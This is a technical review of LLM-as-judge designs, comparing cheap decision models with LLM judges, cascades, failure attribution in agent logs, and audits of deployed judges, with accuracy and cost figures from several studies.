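Each decision model was compared with three LLM judges on nine panels, for a total of 27 comparisons per model. Jev was significantly more accurate in 4 and significantly less accurate in 4. The Decider was better in 8 and worse in 5. A difference that isn't significant doesn't prove that two judges are equally good. In 11 of Jev's 27 comparisons, the difference wasn't significant, but a gap of more than 5 points couldn't be ruled out. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, depending on the judges and on whether the LLM read one criterion or the whole rubric.

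Giving the LLM judges the whole rubric in one call hardly changed these results. Jev was then significantly worse in 3 comparisons and the Decider in 6. Requests per judge fell from 5,003 to 1,021, but the cost fell by only 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek, because most of it comes from output.

Only four of the 27 changes in accuracy between the two modes were significant. With the whole rubric, Luna and Gemini each gained about 6 points on the essays, while Luna lost 5.3 on the long answers and Gemini lost 4.5 on the assistant replies. Excluding the essays, the average changes ranged from −0.7 to +1.2 points. One call per criterion therefore cost more but was no more accurate overall, which agrees with what Dev and colleagues found for most of their judges.

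### Errors the judges share

Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels that use a scale, 84 in all, to see whether an LLM judge would correct them. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

The judges would repeat some errors even without shared errors on particular cases, because they all tend to mark too low. To estimate how many, Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and correct label. They estimated that independent errors would have produced 50% repeats. For the Decider's confident errors, the actual repeat rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same vendors still repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors and 80% of the Decider's.

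A cascade never passes these cases on, because the decision model is most confident about them. Passing them on would rarely help, because the fallback model would usually give the same answer.

### Doubts about the labels

An "error" in this study is a verdict that differs from the human label, and some of the labels look wrong. For example, one answer claimed that LED televisions use light-emitting diodes to create images. Two of three raters called it "entirely accurate". Jev and all three LLM judges marked it down, and the LLM judges explained that the diodes only light the screen from behind.

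Several raters had labelled 72 of the confident errors, and they disagreed on 62 of those. Nearly half of the essay labels fall halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch round them up, which makes judges look stricter than they are. On the assistant replies, always guessing the most common level for each quality matches 60% of the labels, more than Jev or any LLM judge. On the long answers, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the text matches 68%.

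Some of the shared errors are probably cases where the judges followed the written criterion and the raters used a convention that wasn't in it. A cascade can't show a gain on a case where both judges are right and the label is wrong. But bad labels don't explain all the shared errors. On the health panel, physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors in a separate sample, and the LLM judges still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated it in 10.

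### Cascades on the nine panels

Rao and Callison-Burch then used the recorded verdicts to calculate how cascades would have performed. They compared each cascade with the best single judge on the panel, a stricter test than comparing it with the fallback. With Jev as the cheap judge and the threshold that worked best on the test cases themselves, the largest gain was 2.0 points. When they chose the threshold on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, the largest gain was 1.5 points, and cascades did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels.

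The gain of 2.0 points on the health panel came from the cases Jev kept, which were 270 of 406, or 66.5%. Jev was right on 86.3% of them and Gemini on 83.3%, and a 3-point lead on 66.5% of cases adds 2.0 points overall. Only Jev was right on 18 of the kept cases and only Gemini on 10, so the gain could be due to chance.

Asking the LLM judges to reason harder raised the largest gain to 2.7 points, still with an ideal threshold. More expensive fallbacks did no better. On the assistant replies, a cascade that used them gained 3.7 points over the other judges in that test, but Gemini 3.8 Flash alone beat the cascade by 1.4 points and is cheaper than the Gemini model in that test.

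On the essays, the Decider was so much more accurate than the LLM judges that its cascade beat the fallback by 17 points. But asking the Decider for a position on the scale, instead of a choice between levels, was even more accurate and needed no fallback. Some version of the Decider was the best single judge on six of the nine panels.

The savings are more convincing. When the LLM judges assessed one criterion at a time, a cascade starting with Jev could roughly match the best LLM judge for less than half its cost on seven of the nine panels, though it lost up to 1.8 points on new texts. It saved little on the essays and the whole chats. On the essays, Jev's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors (AUROC 49%, against 57–70% on the other scales).

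When the LLM judges read the whole rubric at once, the cascade halved the cost on only four panels. In this setup, a single doubtful criterion triggers a full call for the text. On the replies based on a fact, passing on 38% of the judgments sent 82% of the texts to the fallback. A developer who batches criteria should therefore estimate savings from the share of texts passed on.

Judges don't always share this many errors. Combining the pipeline with the single prompt helped in *PremiseCheck*, but both systems had to check every comment, so the combination didn't provide the savings of a cascade.

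### Choosing when to reason

The fallback can also be the same model with reasoning turned on. *Reasoning Is Not Free* tested Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on three sets of answer pairs. Reasoning again helped in maths and coding, which had the largest gains per extra token. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made verdicts worse by introducing irrelevant considerations. Larger models had less to gain because they were already more accurate without it.

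The paper's system, RACER, is a router rather than a cascade. It uses the question and the two answers to pick a mode before the judge gives a verdict. This avoids an extra first call on difficult pairs, but the router can't use the judge's confidence in a first verdict. RACER learns to maximize correct verdicts while keeping average token use within a budget.

A router can overspend when new questions differ from its training data. RACER therefore gives extra weight in training to pairs that it judged wrongly, and separately to pairs that cost a lot. A wrong verdict counts e^(1/τ) times as much as a right one, where the developer chooses τ. This is 2.7 times with τ = 1 and 7.4 times with τ = 0.5. In the paper's experiments on unfamiliar data, RACER had a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than the other routers.

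### Having the large model check the small one

In the designs so far, a cheap score decides which cases the large model sees. In *Adaptive Reasoning Executor* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the large model sees every case. A small model answers each question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks the answer. The system returns answers that pass, and Gemini solves the remaining questions itself with full reasoning. This saves money only if checking an answer costs less than working one out.

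Ling and colleagues had Gemini check answers either by judging the whole answer at once or by splitting it into steps and labelling each one, stopping at the first mistake. The table shows accuracy and the cost per 100 questions on school maths (GSM8K), secondary-school science (MMLU) and a difficult maths competition (AIME 2024).

| System | GSM8K | MMLU | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B alone | 85.3%, $0.004 | 67.7%, $0.004 | 6.7%, $0.01 |
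| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 96.4%, $1.80 | 94.6%, $1.59 | 93.3%, $15.32 |
| Both, verdict at once | 93.5%, $0.30 | 92.8%, $0.69 | 93.3%, $15.33 |
| Both, step by step | 93.7%, $0.51 | 93.0%, $0.89 | 93.3%, $15.63 |

On the easier questions, in GSM8K and MMLU, checking the whole answer at once cut the cost by 84% and 56% and lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The 2.9-point loss on GSM8K means Gemini accepted roughly a fifth or more of the small model's wrong answers. Checking step by step was only 0.2 points more accurate on both sets, and cost 72% more on GSM8K and 29% more on MMLU.

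Sending only doubtful cases to the larger model saved no money on AIME because the small model almost never found the answer. Ling and colleagues reduced the cost of the step-by-step version on AIME to $12.34 by giving Gemini the steps it had already marked correct. On GSM8K, the same change raised the cost to $0.62 and lowered accuracy slightly, probably because Gemini checked the steps again.

### Savings with and without better verdicts

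For error detection, a cascade can use the cheap judge's verdict instead of its confidence and send only the outputs it flags to the larger model. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 50 of them faulty, the pipeline flagged 46 faulty answers and 249 correct ones. A large model with a single prompt checked all 1,000, caught 40 faulty answers and wrongly flagged 47 or 48 correct ones. Now suppose the large model, with the same prompt, checks only the 295 answers that the pipeline flagged.

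If the two judges' errors are independent, the single prompt confirms about 37 of the 46 faulty answers and repeats only 12 of the 249 false alarms. About 75% of the final flags are then correct, compared with 46% for the single prompt alone, but the cascade misses three more faulty answers. If the errors overlap completely, all 40 faulty answers that the single prompt catches and all its false alarms are among the 295, so the cascade gives the same verdicts as the single prompt.

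In both cases, the cascade costs about 1.5 cents per answer instead of 3.3, at the prices of the four-claim example with GPT-5.4 as decomposer and Jev as verifier. It saves money because the pipeline is cheap and settles 70% of the answers by itself. The cascade's flags become more reliable only if the two judges raise false alarms on different answers. A developer can check this before building the cascade by running both judges on the same labelled outputs and counting the cases that only one gets right.

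## Which design finds errors in long agent runs and in deployed systems?

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web, running code and passing results to other agents. When a run fails, the mistake may be in one step out of a hundred. Later steps build on that mistake, so one wrong click can lead to several failed attempts that look worse than the click.

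Checking each step of a long agent run in a separate call is expensive because the judge usually needs the earlier steps to tell whether the current one is wrong. If a log has n steps of equal length and each call reads everything up to and including the current step, the calls together read (n + 1) / 2 times as much text as a single call that reads the whole log. For 50 steps, that is 25.5 times as much.

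### Finding the step where a run went wrong

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Of these logs, 126 have at most 10 steps, and the other 58 have between 5 and 130.

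GPT-4o looked for the decisive step in three ways:

- All at once: it reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers wrong.
- Binary search: it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

The table shows how often it was right when it didn't have the correct answer to the agents' task.

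| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Tokens per long log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% | – |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

Reading the whole log at once was the most accurate way to identify the agent that made the error, probably because this requires comparing what several agents did. In long logs, going step by step found the exact step most often, but its lead over reading all at once was about three logs. In short logs, all three methods found the exact step less often than random guessing would. When the correct answer to the task was available, the step-by-step method's accuracy on short logs rose to 25.5%. In the longest logs, every method's accuracy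 for the exact step was close to zero. When any answer within five steps of the right one counted as correct, reading all at once was the most accurate, at 43% compared with 34% for step by step.

Judging step by step used five times as many tokens as reading the whole log at once. Stopping at the first flagged step saves tokens but also causes errors. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of correct steps, 59% of searches end before they reach a mistake at step 30. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o name the agent at fault from the whole log and then go through only that agent's steps. This found the decisive step in 12.3% of long logs and used almost nine times as many tokens as reading all at once.

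### Results from 2026

Newer models do much better on the same logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52% of short logs and 36% of long ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46% and 39%. Judging from the percentages, the test included only 28 long logs, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

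*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reran the three original methods and compared them with newer ones. The table shows how often each method found the exact step where the agent went wrong, in short and long logs.

| Method | GPT-4o: short / long | Qwen3.5 9B: short / long |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 14.8% / 6.9% | 17.5% / 11.5% |
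| Step by step | 20.6% / 13.8% | 10.6% / 16.1% |
| Binary search | 22.2% / 4.6% | 2.7% / 13.8% |
| ErrorProbe | 38.6% / 21.8% | 39.7% / 21.8% |
| SOAP | – | 47.6% / 34.5% |

How a pipeline splits the work matters more than whether it splits it. Reading the log step by step again beat reading it all at once on long logs, but on short logs the ranking depended on the model. ErrorProbe, a pipeline that proposes an explanation for the failure and then verifies it, beat all three simple methods with both models.

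SOAP scores each step from a model's internal activations, and raises the score of an earlier step if suspicious later steps depend on it. This counters the tendency to blame the visible consequences of a mistake. Zheng and colleagues also found that models' activations contain information missing from their answers. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters named the right step in at most 14% of short logs with any prompt they tried, but a probe trained on its activations identified the right step in 48%. Both methods need a model with public weights.

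Decision models can do this work too. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. BLADE uses Jev, the decision model from several earlier examples, to estimate which earlier steps each step relied on. Jev then checks whether the agent used that information faithfully, misread it or passed on an existing error. Finally, it reads the whole log again with these findings and identifies the decisive step.

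On 1,228 failed runs, BLADE was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more accurate than Jev given the whole log at once. The gain came from checking a few well-chosen pairs of steps and then judging the run as a whole. Information about which steps depended on each other gave mixed results on its own, while the findings about misuse added 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four groups of runs where Guo and colleagues tested this. On three groups, checking every pair of steps was no better than checking only the 13–23% that Jev rated most relevant.

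Pipelines can still miss or discard the decisive error at any stage. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which describes another staged system, reports that 42% of the system's wrong answers came from never flagging the decisive step. In 18%, the system flagged the step but later discarded it, and in 40% it kept the step to the end but chose another one.

### Problems with the labels

Some of the Who&When labels may be wrong about what caused the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 26 of the 58 long logs contain a crash in the harness, the software that runs the agents. In 25 of these, the harness supplied the final answer, but the label names an agent.

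A method can also score well because the labels tend to fall at the same step. In a set of customer-service runs in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time. In most of these failures, the agent gave up, and by convention the label marks the step where it did. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs, they could confirm a decisive step for only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

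Naming the step that caused a failure also assumes that somebody knows the run failed. Naagarajan and Streif used a single prompt to have a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model judge whether each run had succeeded. The model classified 99% of the runs as failures. Its confidence had an AUROC of 43%, compared with 72% for a count of the steps in each run.

Who&When Pro, a larger successor, has less doubtful labels because its builders inserted the errors themselves. They took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the 12,326 that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs because models already find nearly all the errors in them.

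### Judging whole runs or single steps

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares holistic with fine-grained judging. Its benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs from research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. Each pair is an original and a copy with one error inserted in the reasoning, the tool use or the final report. The judge scores both versions separately and is counted as right only if the original gets the higher score.

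The next table shows the accuracy of four judges that read the whole run or report and scored it with a rubric.

| Error | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: overlooks gaps in the findings | 30% | 40% | 15% | 58% |
| Reasoning: repeats the same searches | 38% | 41% | 21% | 48% |
| Reasoning: omits or invents evidence | 20% | 34% | 21% | 38% |
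| Tools: picks the wrong tool | 64% | 91% | 82% | 36% |
| Tools: wrong search details or irrelevant results | 60% | 55% | 49% | 28% |
| Tools: claim has no support in the source | 46% | 37% | 52% | 24% |
| Report: incomplete or off topic | 40% | 40% | 29% | 43% |
| Report: bad citations, missing evidence or invented facts | 52% | 34% | 37% | 43% |
| Report: poor writing | 43% | 37% | 27% | 43% |
| Report: incoherent | 55% | 48% | 48% | 66% |

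No judge did well on everything. Opus was good at noticing a wrong tool (though there were only 11 such cases) but poor at noticing weak reasoning. The open-weight gpt-oss 120B had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A tie counts as a failure, so a low score doesn't mean that a judge preferred the faulty version. Qwen3 32B scored 0% on reasoning, presumably because it nearly always gave both versions the same mark.

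Wang and colleagues then had four judges score a single step or passage (fine-grained) instead of the whole (holistic). The next table gives holistic accuracy, then fine-grained accuracy.

| Judge | Reasoning, rubric | Reasoning, no rubric | Report, rubric | Report, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1% / 20% | 4% / 26% | 15% / 34% | 11% / 25% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% / 21% | 0% / 34% | 40% / 46% | 15% / 38% |
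| GPT-5.4 | 37% / 56% | 23% / 56% | 38% / 55% | 32% / 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% / 55% | 25% / 56% | 33% / 57% | 13% / 23% |

Fine-grained judging did better than holistic judging in all 16 comparisons. It was especially useful for errors confined to one place, such as a repeated search or missing evidence. Holistic judging was better at detecting reports that had drifted off topic and agents that had reflected too little on their findings, because these errors depend on the whole task.

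A pipeline would probably achieve a smaller gain. The fine-grained judge apparently scored the step or passage that contained the error, while a pipeline has to score every step without knowing which one is wrong. Each extra score costs money and can raise a false alarm, and REFLECT doesn't measure false alarms on sound steps.

A rubric raised accuracy on reports for all four judges, by as much as 34 points for fine-grained judging with Gemini. On reasoning tasks, the rubric barely changed fine-grained accuracy for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and lowered it for both Qwen models. Asking for written reasoning before the score helped mainly when strong judges scored reports.

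### A production judge that rejected good queries

In a deployed system, a judge can run for months before anyone compares its judgments with people's. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) made this comparison in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, for a system that turns questions about telecom customers into SQL, the language of database queries. Several models write a query for each question, and GPT-4o mini makes the final check of whether the query answers it. Code can run the query but can't determine whether the result answers the question.

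Analysts had noticed that the judge rejected sensible queries. The audit started with 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged. The judge's agreement with human labels on these was close to chance (kappa 0.04), and it had flagged 148 of the 192 correct queries. On 200 randomly chosen queries, kappa was 0.42.

About two-thirds of the false alarms had the same cause. One column contains grades coded A to E and z, all valid. When E or z appeared in the preview of the results, the judge treated only A to D as valid and rejected the query. Removing the preview from the prompt raised kappa on the 234 queries to 0.37 and nearly eliminated the false alarms, but the judge then missed 60% of the faulty queries. None of the four new prompts made the judge as good as a stronger model.

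| Judge | Kappa, 234 mostly flagged queries | Kappa, 200 random queries | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, self-hosted | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

Qwen, with 27 billion parameters, was about as accurate as Opus at one three-hundredth of the cost. In a separate sample, people reviewed 96 queries on which the two models disagreed and sided with Qwen 57 times, a lead that could be due to chance. The cost ratio is rough. The audit lists Opus at $30 per 1,000 verdicts, but its token counts and prices work out to about $52. At the current price of Opus 5.5, the same tokens would cost about $14. The figure for Qwen assumes a graphics processor that is kept busy and rented at $0.30 an hour. Reserving one around the clock costs $7.20 a day, as much as 240 Opus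 verdicts at the listed $30 rate.

For important queries, Liu and colleagues use GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen and Opus together, and accept a verdict only if all three agree. On the 234 queries, this gave a kappa of 0.79 and settled 89.7% of cases. The rest go to a person. Kappa was about 0.7 for Qwen or Opus alone and only 0.73 when the majority decided every case, so most of the improvement comes from leaving out the disputed cases. The three judges cost $31 per 1,000 queries, and the human reviews cost another $15 to $30.

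Adding the older judge, GPT-4o mini, to GPT-5.4 mini lowered kappa from 0.63 to 0.57 when a query was flagged only if both judges flagged it. Where the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 mini was right 142 times and GPT-4o mini 12 times. For GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen, the split was 12 to 7. As with a cascade, a developer can count these disagreements before paying for another judge, and a lopsided split means that the weaker judge adds mostly noise.

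The audit compares models as final judges and doesn't test whether splitting that judgment would help. But a verifier in a pipeline can also invent a rule, so the fault the audit found could occur in either design.

### When the agent changes and the judge stays the same

A judge that passes such an audit may still become unreliable after the agent's next update. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three fixed judges check code patches written by 35 versions of a coding agent for the same 250 software issues. The judges read the issue and the patch, and the software's own tests determined whether the patch was correct.

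Across agent versions, the share of failed patches that a judge accepted ranged from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol and from 7.5% to 95% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When agents were compared on the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of OpenHands, another coding agent, though on the same set of issues.

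Correcting the score with error rates from the previous version can make matters worse. If a judge accepts a share TPR of correct outputs and a share FPR of faulty ones, the usual correction is

true success rate = (accepted share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the old agent succeeds on 50% of tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct outputs and 50% of its faulty ones, which is 70% of all outputs. The new agent succeeds on 52%, but its faulty outputs look better, so the judge accepts 65% of them and still accepts 90% of the correct ones. The accepted share rises by 8 points to 78%, although the true improvement is 2 points. Applying the formula with the judge's error rates for the old agent gives a success rate of (0.78 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 70%, an apparent improvement of 20 points. In the data for 20 pairs of versions, this correction raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and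 made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases.

A judge can even reverse the ranking of two agents. In simulated shop conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 71% of tasks and GPT-4o 62% by the official score, but GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude. The shop's policy forbids using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude often did both, and GPT-6 Sol cited this in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. The official score does not check for this. Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on what the developer wants to measure, which the developer has to decide before comparing judges.

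### Checking either design after launch

Li recommends labelling both versions' outputs on the same randomly chosen tasks, with a rough minimum of about 40 tasks, which gives a valid but imprecise estimate. To detect a 5-point difference between two similar versions, a developer with 300 test tasks would have to label about 200 of them, and using a judge's verdicts would reduce that number by only 7%. Rerunning the judge on old labelled outputs can still help detect that a vendor has changed the judge's underlying model, but it can't reveal errors on the new agent's outputs.

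These experiments used single-prompt judges. A pipeline has an additional weakness, because it raises more false alarms when replies contain more claims. In the earlier example, the verifier wrongly rejected 3% of true claims, and the pipeline flagged 26% of correct answers with ten claims. If a new support model writes replies with 15 claims, the pipeline flags 37% of correct replies, even though the verifier is as accurate as before. The developer therefore has to measure false alarms on whole replies again, and label some individual claims to find out which step changed.

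Liu and colleagues repeat their audit whenever the database structure or a judge's model changes, not on fixed dates. A shop should do the same when it changes its support model or refund policy. The sample must include replies that passed the check, because labelling only flagged replies measures false alarms but not misses. If the check flags 80 of 1,000 replies, the shop could label all 80 and a random 100 of the other 920. Each faulty reply among those 100 would represent about nine faulty replies that reached customers.
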